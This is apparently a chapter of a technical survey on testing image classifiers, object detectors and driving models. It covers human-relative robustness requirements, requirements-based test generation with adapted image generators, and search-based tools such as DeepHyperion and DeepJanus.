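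Prediction-preservation is a metamorphic relation measured over many images, so it needs no labels:

s(f, P(T, t_p)) ≥ s(f, P(T, ε))

For a classifier, s is the share of image pairs in which the model gives the original and the altered copy the same label. The limit t_p is the point at which people's answers begin to change. The right-hand side is the same share for only the smallest visual changes, those of at most ε. Hu and colleagues do not require 100%, the score for comparing every image with itself, because a model might not be able to reach it.

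A model can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose it labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly both before and after a blur, but 50 right answers have become wrong and 50 wrong ones have become right. Its accuracy is still 90%, even though 100 labels have changed. A model may also keep most of its labels but lose accuracy because the few that changed were right.

Neither requirement shows that a model is accurate on unaltered images. A model that labels every picture "not a car" satisfies both, because its accuracy and labels stay the same after any transformation. A tester therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images.

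### Finding where people begin to fail

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern between images limited further processing in the brain, to make the comparison with a model fairer. For each of the eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet images and collected five answers per image, for a total of 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. They ran a second experiment with four transformations on CIFAR-10, whose images have a much lower resolution.

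To find the limits, they sorted the image pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. A statistical test then identified the visual change at which people did significantly worse. These are the limits in the paper's table (its running text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness):

| Transformation | ImageNet: correctness (t_c) | ImageNet: prediction (t_p) | CIFAR-10: correctness (t_c) | CIFAR-10: prediction (t_p) |
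|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People tolerate a lot of blur, noise and compression when they only have to spot a car in an ImageNet picture. The compression limit falls from 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.60 on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, so a tester cannot reuse the limits from one kind of image on another.

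Some of the limits look imprecise. With contrast changes on ImageNet, people's answers begin to change at 0.28, but their accuracy doesn't drop until 0.77. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops first. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so a "changed" answer can also come from two people who disagree. Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits were stable by re-estimating them from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no significant difference. This is a mild test, because two such subsets share 60% of their images on average.

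The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With few answers per interval, only a large drop is statistically significant, so people look more tolerant than they are and the model has to tolerate larger image changes. A larger experiment would detect smaller drops and narrow the range of changes the model has to tolerate.

### Testing ResNet50 with noise

To check ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 images from the ImageNet validation set and added noise up to the limit of 0.91. The model could tell cars from other things in 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy copies. The gap is 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a model must have a gap of zero or less with 95% confidence, so the tester adds 1.645 standard deviations to the measured gap:

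0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

The result is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the gap is 0.0011 and the standard deviation is 0.0045:

0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085

This rule is very strict. A model that exactly meets the requirement has a true gap of zero, and its measured gap varies around zero by chance. It passes only when the measured gap is at least 1.645 standard deviations below zero, which happens in 5% of tests. With the standard deviation measured for ResNet50, a model would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. If its accuracy on clean images were 99.53%, it would need more than 100% on noisy ones.

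Larger batches would reduce the standard deviation, but a model would still have to do better with noise than without it to pass reliably. The test does not show that noise harms ResNet50, because the measured gap is smaller than one standard deviation.

One remedy is to allow a small loss that the user can accept. If that loss is one percentage point, the bound has to stay below 0.01 instead of zero. ResNet50, with a bound of 0.0145, would still fail, but a model with no true loss would pass about half the time at the same standard deviation, and more often with larger batches. In the group's later paper, *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) ask that performance remain "reasonably unaffected" by changes in the operating environment, a wording that permits such a margin.

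### The results for 13 models

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95% confidence. Because the rule is so strict, the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the pass or fail result. The ImageNet models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and some kept slightly more of their labels across the whole range than under the smallest changes. The CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8 points. Under contrast changes, the worst of them also kept about ten percentage points fewer of its labels than required.

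Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, two of the seven models changed places markedly:

| Model | Rank on CIFAR-10-C | Rank on correctness (gap) | Rank on prediction (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAT | 1 | 5 (4.84 points) | 1 (2.17 points) |
| RLATAugMixNoJSD | 2 | 2 (2.83 points) | 7 (6.25 points) |

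If these figures are right, RLATAugMixNoJSD is accurate on compressed images but ties with one other model for changing its labels most often. However, the figures for both models are hard to reconcile with their accuracy. RLAT was right on 99.27% of the originals and 94.43% of the compressed copies, so at least 4.84% of its answers went from right to wrong. It can therefore have kept at most 95.16% of its labels, but the table reports 97.73%.

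RLATAugMixNoJSD has the opposite discrepancy. Its accuracy implies it kept at least 96.0% of its "car" or "not car" answers, but the table reports 93.65%. Both tests use the same limit of 0.60, and the figures for the other five models are consistent. Swapping the two models' figures for kept labels would bring both close to the possible range, so they may be reversed in the table. In that case RLAT, the best model on the benchmark, would be fifth on correctness and last on prediction.

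### More classes and the whole range of change

Spotting a car is easy. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat still correctly answers "not a car", which partly explains the accuracies above 99%. Hu and colleagues chose two classes to stay within their budget. They also picked each transformation's settings uniformly at random, which may not match how often the conditions occur. They reply that the right distribution depends on the application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

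A follow-up by the same group deals with some of these limits. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 16 classes, 14 transformations and 7,718 participants. They did not set a limit. They measured accuracy at every degree of visual change and took the average:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

Here a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v. The formula gives every degree of change the same weight, however many test images fall there. A tester can use other weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for a model that will work in the Arctic.

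Shen and colleagues compare a model with people by adding up people's lead wherever they are more accurate, dividing it by people's average accuracy, and subtracting the result from 1. A model that is at least as accurate as people at every degree of change gets an index of 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.532 under median blur and an index of 0.635, which implies an average of about 0.84 for people. A separate index measures how far a model exceeds people, so a lead at one degree of change cannot offset a shortfall at another.

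None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, however, the three best models were more accurate than people above a visual change of about 0.85, where people's accuracy falls quickly. Retraining on about 12,000 images raised the ResNet-50's index for median blur to 0.828. The new training images had the same kind of blur as the test images, so this result does not show that the model would perform better under other changes.

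ImageNet-C also leaves gaps on the continuous scale. Its five severities cover 56% of the scale for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur, compared with 97% for the new test images. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C contains almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet-C score for this noise performed differently when Shen and colleagues tested them across the full scale.

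Human experiments are expensive, so reusing their results helps. People's results did not differ significantly among four kinds of noise, or among five kinds of blur, which suggests that one experiment could cover each group. The models still need a separate test for each kind, because at high severities they did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people could hardly tell the two apart.

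### From labels to detections

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the two requirements to object detectors by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it. Precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, becomes a product:

precision of detection = precision of location × precision of the label, given the location

If neither factor falls when the image changes, their product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the overall one. The reverse does not hold, because a gain in labelling can offset a loss in location.

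Splitting the task into location and labelling can help developers see what to repair. Two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39 for finding people in photographs. One scored 0.77 out of 1 for meeting the location requirement and 0.84 for meeting the labelling requirement. The other scored 0.81 for location and 0.73 for labelling, so its developers should work on labelling first. Splitting the task also lets researchers reuse people's answers for tasks with several steps, which can reduce the time for the human experiments by a third.

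### When people are not the best standard

Hu and colleagues use human performance as the standard because the models are meant to automate tasks that people normally do. They acknowledge that this standard may seem too hard for models to meet. However, models now meet it too easily on some kinds of image.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on huge collections of web images have probably already seen blur, noise and JPEG compression. They therefore made six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. In a laboratory, 19 people sorted distorted images into 16 classes, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. Li and colleagues compared their 11,400 answers with those of 58 vision models.

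The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions. One of these makes up the picture from bent vertical lines, and people did better than every model on its strongest version. The best model did far better than the best person on the other three distortions, which use stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

This does not contradict Shen and colleagues, who found that people outperformed models. They compared models with average human performance on ordinary blur and noise, whereas Li and colleagues compared the best model with the best person and deliberately included images that are hard for people. Whether people or models do better depends partly on which distortions researchers choose.

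For a picture covered in stickers, the range of change that humans tolerate would be too narrow a requirement. A model could lose much of its accuracy beyond that range and still meet the requirement, even though the picture may contain enough information for a correct answer. When Li and colleagues trained one model on these distortions, its accuracy on sticker images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues describe human performance as the minimum to expect of a model, and a user can demand more.

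The rule has the opposite problem on tasks that people cannot do. Suppose nobody can tell two kinds of screw apart in a photograph, and everyone guesses. Blur cannot make their guesses worse, so the human-tolerated range extends to the end of the scale. A model that can tell the screws apart would have to stay accurate even after the blur had erased them. Before using people as the standard, a tester should check that they do well on the original images.

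### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Even a model that is as accurate as people may fail on pictures that people find easy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compare individual mistakes, using an existing set of human answers to distorted pictures. They define severity by the drop in people's accuracy rather than by a formula applied to the image:

severity score = (A_d − A_u) / s_u

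A_d and A_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images after a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The divisor s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A score far below zero means the distortion makes the task much harder for people. The score measures difficulty more directly than Δv, but it requires human answers for every kind and strength of distortion.

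The 65 distorted conditions, together with the undistorted images, fell into four groups. In the hardest group, people did no better than chance, so their mistakes there are of little use for judging a model. In the other three groups, Xu and colleagues measured error consistency, the degree to which two observers fail on the same images beyond chance. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and about 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Models that combine images and language were the most consistently similar to people. Each condition had only four participants, so figures for a single condition are uncertain.

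Li and colleagues also found low agreement between people and models, with values from 0 to 0.4, even though the best models were at least as accurate as people. Different mistakes can be useful when a person and a model check each other's work, but they are more dangerous when a person supervises the model and expects it to fail only where the picture is hard to see.

Correctness-preservation cannot reveal this, because it compares average accuracies. A tester has to look at individual images, which is possible here because Hu and colleagues collected five people's answers for each one. The first images to examine are those that all five people recognised but the model got wrong.

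## How can a written requirement be turned into test images?

The tolerance requirements of Hu and colleagues compare a model's performance before and after an image is changed. Other requirements concern what the image shows. For example, a driving model should not accelerate towards a car just ahead, whatever the car looks like and whatever the light. Testing this requires many different images of cars just ahead, which altered copies of a few photographs will not provide.

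In requirements-based testing, testers write test cases from a description of what the system should do, without using its source code. *Requirements-Based Test Generation*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues, dates this way of generating tests to 1994. Developers of aircraft and medical devices have to trace each test to the requirement it provides evidence for. They can then see which requirement the system broke when a test fails, and which requirements have no tests. Testers used to judge how thorough such a set of tests was by how much of the program, or of a model of it, the tests exercised. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues instead defined coverage measures on the formal requirements themselves.

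Nobody can write the precondition of a vision model's requirement as a formula over pixel values. RBT4DNN, a method by Mozumder and colleagues, instead trains an image generator on example images of what the requirement's words describe, then prompts the generator with the same words to produce new images.

### A rule narrower than the law

Virginia's driving code forbids following another vehicle too closely, and the state's driver's manual explains "closely" with a two-, three- or four-second rule. Mozumder and colleagues turn part of this law into a necessary condition, which every law-abiding model should meet. The precondition is that the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, which they take to be closer than any of the rules allows. The postcondition is that the model must not accelerate, though it does not have to brake. Because the precondition is narrower than the law and the postcondition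 is more lenient, a model that breaks this requirement should also be breaking the law.

For a model h, the requirement has the form

for every image x: pre(x) ⇒ post(h(x))

A violation is an image that meets the precondition but for which the model's output breaks the postcondition. If an image does not meet the precondition, the requirement allows any output.

The argument about the law depends on speed. At 18 km/h (5 metres per second), a car travels 10 metres in two seconds, so a slower car can be less than 10 metres behind another and still keep a two-second gap. For example, when a queue of traffic starts to move, a driver eight metres behind the next car may accelerate gently without doing anything wrong. The requirement does not include speed, and a single camera image does not show it.

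Necessary conditions also permit some very bad driving. A model that brakes and keeps the wheel straight on every image would meet six of the seven driving requirements in the study, failing only the requirement to accelerate when the light is green and the road ahead is clear.

### Sentences built from a glossary

Free text is often vague, so every requirement follows the template "If [precondition], then the model shall [postcondition]". Both halves consist of glossary terms, which are phrases that the developers define in advance and that are either true or false of an image or an output. Writers can join terms with "and" or "or" and negate them with "no" or "not". Some terms stand for several others. For example, "within 10 meters" covers three distance bands (up to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to 10 meters), and "black hair" also means not brown, not blond and not bald.

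Terms in the postcondition translate directly into checks on the output. "Accelerate" means the predicted acceleration is above zero. "Label as a hyponym of bird" means the label is one of ImageNet's 59 bird classes.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets:

| Images | Requirements | Example | Source of the terms for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 7: label as 7 | Measurements of thickness, slant and height |
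| Portraits (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | Eyeglasses and wavy hair: label as eyeglasses | A question-answering model, or existing human labels |
| Simulated driving scenes (SGSM) | 7 | A vehicle close ahead in the same lane: do not accelerate | Scene graphs |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 4 | Feathers, wings, a beak and two legs: label as some kind of bird | A question-answering model |

The requirements for digits and portraits resemble metamorphic relations, because the label should stay the same when another feature varies. For these requirements, Mozumder and colleagues randomly sampled from the pairs of features that occur together in less than about 1% of the dataset.

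To find images that meet a precondition, the tester must first label the existing images with glossary terms. For driving scenes, a program reads the terms from a scene graph, a network of objects and the relations between them. Suppose the graph records that the camera car is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2. The program follows these links from the camera car and works out that car 17 is in the lane to the left.

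Most photographs come without a scene graph, so Mozumder and colleagues used visual question answering for portraits and animals. They asked MiniCPM, a vision-language model, one question per term, such as whether the object has feathers, and told it to answer only yes or no.

### Adapting an image generator

The generator is Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. It starts from random noise in a latent space and turns it, step by step, into an image that fits the prompt. The same prompt gives a different image when the starting noise is different.

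Prompting Flux with the precondition alone did not work well enough. The traffic looked plausible, but in some images cars came towards the camera in lanes meant for its direction of travel, or the camera height changed. The driving model's training data had no images like these, so a failure on them could be misleading.

Retraining all 12 billion parameters would be expensive, and a rare precondition supplies only a few training images. Mozumder and colleagues therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters as they are and learns a small correction. For a table of parameters W, the adapted version is

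W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the correction needs only 96,000, about 1% as many.

For each requirement, they selected the training images whose terms met the precondition, captioned each one with the precondition's text, and trained a separate LoRA. This took about 80 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor for portraits and driving scenes. They also tried a single LoRA for several requirements, but for the digits, the images it generated met the preconditions less often.

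### One requirement from sentence to verdict

The rule about a vehicle close ahead, S1 in the study, goes through the method as follows:

1. The developer writes the precondition, "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane", and the postcondition, "not accelerate".
2. A program labels 10,885 images from a simulated town with glossary terms, using their scene graphs.
3. It keeps the images in which one vehicle meets all three terms: distance, direction and lane.
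4. The tester trains a LoRA for Flux on these images, with the precondition as the caption.
5. The adapted generator receives the precondition as a prompt and produces 1,000 new images from different noise.
6. The driving model predicts an acceleration for each image. If the prediction is zero or less, the test passes. Otherwise it fails.

The same check works for all 1,000 images, so nobody has to label them. Mozumder and colleagues wrote the checks by hand, which is easy when each one compares a value with zero or looks for a label in a list. Writing checks is harder for ordinary software with complicated outputs. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) evaluates checks (oracles) that language models write for such software.

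### How many images met the precondition

A test result is meaningful only if the image shows what the prompt describes. To check this, Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each glossary term and combined the classifiers' outputs. By this measure, 91.9% of the generated images met their precondition, averaged over the 19 requirements for digits, portraits and driving. The average was 95.2% for portraits and 82.3% for driving scenes. Two existing methods of generating tests rarely produced digits that met a precondition, because neither can target one. One applies image transformations, and the other, DeepHyperion, varies features of the digits.

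The classifiers also make mistakes. The lowest figure for driving was 65%, for the rule about being in the leftmost lane and outside an intersection. Mozumder and colleagues looked at a few images that the classifiers had rejected, and nearly all of them did show the camera car in the left lane, so the actual share may be higher.

Adapting Flux also made the images more like the training data. The Kernel Inception Distance, the statistical measure that Arif and colleagues used on altered images, fell by 75% on average for digits and driving scenes. It hardly fell for portraits labelled by the question-answering model, probably because Flux had already learned from many faces.

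### Failures on 17 of 19 requirements

Each requirement got 1,000 tests, repeated ten times. At least one test failed for 17 of the 19 requirements. The digit classifier, which is 99.49% accurate on the ordinary test set, did worst on very thick sevens and passed about 97% of the tests for the other digits. The portrait classifier missed eyeglasses in more than a tenth of the images for several combinations, including glasses with a hat.

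The driving model did much worse on the three rules about acceleration than on the four about steering. Two of the steering rules had no failures, and the other two had pass rates of 99.7%. The model originally predicted only the steering angle, and Mozumder and colleagues added the acceleration output. Its average squared error in training was 0.331 for acceleration and 0.010 for steering, which fits the pattern of failures, though the two outputs may use different scales. Acceleration is also harder to judge from one image because the right value depends on how fast the car is already going.

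### What "below 11.5%" counts

When many tests fail, the fault may lie with the images. To find out, several of the paper's authors inspected 30 failures from each of the ten sets of tests with a pass rate below 90%. They judged all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7% of them. From this they estimated the rate of false positives, failures on images that do not meet the precondition:

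false-positive rate = (share of failures that miss the precondition) × (share of all tests that fail)

Every rate was below 11.5%, which sounds as if nearly nine in ten failures were real. But the second factor makes it a share of all tests, including those that passed. Requirement S3 tells the model to accelerate if the light is green and there is no vehicle within 10 metres ahead in its lane. None of the 30 inspected failures met this precondition, because every image showed a vehicle too close in front. The first factor is therefore 100%, and the reported rate of 11.3% must be equal to the share of tests that failed:

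1.00 × 0.113 = 0.113

A developer who opened the 113 failed tests in a set of 1,000 would probably find no real errors. All 30 of the failures checked were false alarms, so it is unlikely that more than about a tenth of the failures are real. In these images, the model followed S1 by not accelerating towards a car just ahead.

The first factor alone is the useful figure for a developer. It was generally low in the other nine sets, so most of the inspected failures in them broke the requirement as written. The nine sets cover seven requirements because two of the portrait requirements appear twice, once with human labels and once with labels from the question-answering model.

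The evidence is weaker for the nine requirements with few failures, which the inspection did not cover. A pass rate of 99.7% means three failures in 1,000, but the classifiers classified an average of about 177 in 1,000 driving images as not meeting their precondition, so all three failures could come from such images. These images can also make a model look better than it is, because passing on one is not evidence that the model meets the requirement.

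### Mending the requirement or the generator

S2 requires the model to decelerate when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The model failed often, but the inspected images showed a red light so far down the road that a driver would not need to brake yet. These failures do not count toward the false-positive rate, because the images meet the precondition. The requirement is too strict to be a necessary condition, since a good driver would break it too.

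Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance, such as "within 25 meters". This makes sense at normal city speeds. A car travelling at 50 km/h must decelerate at about 3.9 m/s² to stop within 25 metres, so a driver at that point should already be braking firmly. But a car rolling up to the light at walking pace may not need to brake for several seconds.

With S3, the generator was at fault. Some of its training images showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, which the precondition allows, but the generator had not learned the distance precisely and drew vehicles much closer. Even people find it hard to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in a picture. Mozumder and colleagues removed the 16-to-25-metre images from the training set, trained a new LoRA and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and it was another false alarm.

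This removed the false alarms by making the test easier. The new generator has no examples of a green light with a car 20 metres ahead, so its images no longer test whether the model accelerates in that situation. S3 still counts among the 17 requirements with failures, although nobody confirmed a failure from either set of tests.

### Moths on daisies

Mozumder and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers with benchmark accuracies between 85.4% and 87.1%. The classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. The pass rates are higher than the accuracies because the postcondition is lenient. A classifier that labels a goldfinch as a pelican is wrong on the benchmark but still meets the requirement to name some kind of bird.

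The insect requirement had the lowest pass rate. All three classifiers failed on some of the same images, where their most common wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", both large flowers. One of these images shows a moth on a daisy. ImageNet's list includes both, so it is debatable whether "daisy" is an error. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet has many images like this, with more than one listed object.

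Mistakes that only one classifier made were more informative. One of the three often labelled insects as ticks, which are eight-legged arachnids. Its developers could train it on more pictures of small insects, whereas the problem with the moth on the daisy has to be fixed by changing the requirement or the list of labels.

The paper gives a false-positive rate of 2.3% for the insect tests and calls it very low. If this figure uses the same formula as before, it is a share of all tests. No classifier failed more than 6.3% of the tests, so more than a third of the failures (at least 2.3/6.3) would then be on images that did not meet the precondition.

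### Changing what the rule leaves open

A failed test does not reveal which feature of the image caused the failure. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, start from images on which the model meets a requirement and edit one feature that should not matter. For S1, the colour of the vehicle ahead is irrelevant, so the model should refuse to accelerate towards a blue car if it did so for a black one. In symbols, x′ is the edited copy of x, and the model should satisfy

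(pre(x) ⇒ post(h(x))) ⇒ (pre(x′) ⇒ post(h(x′)))

This method combines a written requirement with a metamorphic relation. The developer lists the irrelevant features in a tree, with general ones such as "vehicle in front" at the top and specific ones such as "type" and "colour" below. For each feature, an image-editing model makes ten edited copies of each of 100 starting images. When an edit leads to a failure, a vision-language model describes the differences between the original and edited images. The tool groups similar descriptions, so that "blue" and "dark blue" count as one, and tests the most common features separately in the next round.

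Changing only the colour of the vehicle ahead caused failures in S1, especially when the new colour was blue, green or teal. Changing the vehicle into a truck also caused failures. Teal came from the descriptions, not the developers' tree. Changing the background caused failures in S3 but not in S1. In the first analysis, blue appeared in 69% of the image pairs, but the editing model may have painted most cars blue, so this figure does not show that blue cars are more dangerous. To find out, a tester has to compare failure rates between colours, with the same number of edits for each.

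The paper also covers a model that detects big rocks in images from NASA's Mars rovers. General instructions to change the weather caused no failures, but adding a dust storm did. The original data contained no dust storms. Dust can hide a rock completely, and then the precondition no longer holds in any useful sense. The tester therefore has to check that the rock is still visible.

The developer decides which features are irrelevant and can get this wrong. For example, if the rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, it no longer applies once a tool has turned the bus into an ordinary car. Some background edits to the S3 images also caused the classifiers to label the precondition as unmet.

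### Traffic rules and lists of conditions

Other researchers start from descriptions that are not complete requirements. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a list of operating conditions, including fog, low light, glaring sun, snow and dust storms, but no rules about driving. The method writes each condition into a prompt, and a generative model fills in the masked part of an image that contains a white car, a truck or a drone. A second prompt lists styles to avoid, such as a cartoon or a painting. The test checks whether a detector still finds the object, so it is a metamorphic test with more varied weather than a simple filter can produce.

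Traffic rules can also guide the generator directly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes CTG, a diffusion method that generates driving scenarios in which traffic follows rules chosen by the user. These scenarios consist of vehicle paths, so a tester would still need a simulator to turn them into camera images. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve, produces driving video and accepts scene descriptions in ordinary language. A video could show the car's speed, which would help with rules such as S1. But a scene description contains no postcondition, so the tester has to add one.

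### Errors that the tests share with the model

Mozumder and colleagues train RBT4DNN's generator on the same images as the model under test, to avoid failures on images the model would never encounter. They aim for images as diverse as the training images that meet the precondition, and the mix of glossary terms in the generated images is close to that in the training data. But all the driving scenes come from one simulated town. If that town has no worn lane markings or flooded roads, the tests will contain hardly any, and a model that never learned to handle them can still pass. Editing the images afterwards, as in SeFaR, adds some of this variety if someone thinks of the feature or the editing model happens to produce it.

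Errors in the labels can spread in the same way. The labels determine which images the generator learns from, and the classifiers that check its output also learn from labelled images. If the labels are consistently wrong, for instance if they give the wrong lane for cars on bends, the generator may draw the wrong scene and the classifiers may accept it. Even human labels were unreliable for hair. The classifiers accepted only 54.6% of the real test photographs labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten of the rejected photographs and found that one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair.

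The template makes the grammar of a requirement somewhat less vague, but the requirement can still be wrong. One ImageNet requirement is that an animal with no limbs and no ears must be labelled a snake. Slugs have neither, and ImageNet has a class for them, so a classifier that correctly labels a slug breaks the rule. One driving requirement forbids steering right when the car is in the rightmost lane outside an intersection, but on a right-hand bend the car has to steer right to stay in its lane. A developer can catch such mistakes with little effort by checking each requirement against correctly labelled photographs and recordings of good human driving before generating any images.

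## How do search and generative models find new failures?

RBT4DNN draws its test images at random from those that meet a requirement. When a driving model passes 997 of 1,000 such tests, almost all the computing time goes into scenes the model handles well. A search instead uses the result of each test to choose the next one. If a classifier becomes less sure of a handwritten seven as the stroke gets thicker, the search keeps thickening the stroke until the predicted label changes.

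The search needs a way to make small changes that leave a sensible picture. Random changes to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit mostly add specks. Model-based test generation instead changes a description of the picture and redraws it:

1. Describe the picture by parameters, such as the points that fix the shape of a pen stroke.
2. Choose values for the parameters and render the image.
3. Run the vision model and measure how close it came to an error.
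4. Change the parameters of the most useful inputs and return to step 2.

In this name, "model" means the input model, which describes the images, not the vision model under test. The input model's parameters describe the whole scene or object, whereas PROBE, which searched for failures of a screw detector, used seven parameters for a patch of colour on an existing photograph.

### Digits as curves, roads as points

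*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses two input models. The first represents a digit as Bézier curves, which are smooth lines shaped by a few control points. A program converts an existing digit into curves, the search moves some of the control points slightly, and another program turns the curves back into a 28 × 28 image. The second represents a road as points along its centre line. A simulator draws the road, and a neural network steers a car along it by predicting the steering angle from the camera image.

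The search also needs a number, called the fitness, for how close the system came to an error. For a digit it is

fitness(x) = p(expected class) − highest p(any other class)

where p is the classifier's confidence. If a classifier gives a five a confidence of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", the fitness is 0.50. It falls to zero when the two classes tie and is negative when the label is wrong. For driving, the fitness is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre from the middle of the lane. It becomes negative when the car's centre leaves the lane. In both cases the search tries to make the fitness as low as possible.

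The expected class comes from the original digit, which assumes that a reshaped five is still a five.

### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the border

Riccio and Tonella's DeepJanus (2020) uses the same two input models. As Zohdinasab and colleagues describe it, it looks for pairs of similar inputs that lead to different behaviour, one correct and one wrong. Such a pair might be two roads that differ only in one bend, where the car stays in its lane on the first road and leaves it on the second. For a pair (a, b), this means that

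fitness(a) > 0 > fitness(b), and a and b are close together

The search also rewards distance between its solutions, so that it does not keep returning to the same place.

A pair locates the border between correct and wrong behaviour more precisely than a single failure does. Suppose the car manages a bend with a radius of 20 metres and fails at 19. The developer then knows the limit for that road. If real roads have bends that tight, the model needs work; otherwise, the failure is of little interest. But a list of pairs does not show what the failures have in common.

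### DeepHyperion: the hardest input for each combination of features

DeepHyperion sorts inputs into a map whose axes are features that people can read, such as the slant and boldness of a digit. Each cell holds the input with the lowest fitness found so far for that combination. The method is an application of MAP-Elites, a general search algorithm from 2015:

```
start with an empty map
create starting inputs; measure their features and fitness
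choose a varied subset and place each input in its cell
repeat until the time runs out:
    pick a filled cell at random
    copy its input and change the copy slightly
    if the copy is not valid, change it again
    measure the features and fitness of the copy
    find the cell that matches its features
    if the cell is empty, or its occupant has a higher fitness:
        put the copy in the cell
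return the map
```

A small map with invented numbers shows the effect. All the inputs are fives, and each cell gives the lowest fitness found:

| | Leaning left | Upright | Leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bold | empty | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The search starts with the upright five of medium thickness, which the classifier recognises easily. Changing the curves produces a thin upright five with a fitness of 0.1. The search stores it because its cell is empty. Later the search selects this thin five and tilts it to the left, and the classifier labels it a nine, with a fitness of −0.6. The search then produces another thin, left-leaning five with a fitness of −0.3, but discards it because the cell already holds a worse failure.

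DeepHyperion picks its next starting point from all filled cells with equal probability, so it explores bold digits as well as thin ones. A search that only pursued the lowest fitness would now keep producing thin, left-leaning fives. The cell for bold, left-leaning fives is empty because DeepHyperion never produced one, so the classifier's behaviour on them is unknown.

### Choosing the axes

The map is readable only if its axes measure features that people recognize. Zohdinasab and colleagues looked at digits, named the features they noticed and rated 630 images for them. They then looked for formulas that agreed with the ratings. They measured boldness as the number of bright pixels, slant as the slope of a line fitted through the digit, and discontinuity, meaning gaps in the stroke, as the distance between the digit's separate pieces.

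The correlation with the human ratings was 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for slant. The researchers dropped a fourth feature, smoothness, because its correlation was only 0.05 and the raters often disagreed with one another about it. Since the correlation for slant was only 0.43, the column labelled "leaning left" probably contains some digits that a person would call upright.

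### The comparison with DeepJanus and DLFuzz

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and with DLFuzz, which changes pixels directly and aims for high neuron coverage. They gave each tool an hour per run to test a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy. They gave DeepHyperion and DeepJanus ten hours per run to test the lane-keeping system, but could not use DLFuzz there because it can alter only single camera images, not the road.

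| Tool | Failures per run, digits | Failures per run, driving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | 1,163 to 7,292, depending on the axes | 140 to 213, depending on the axes |
| DLFuzz | 111 | – |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5.2 |

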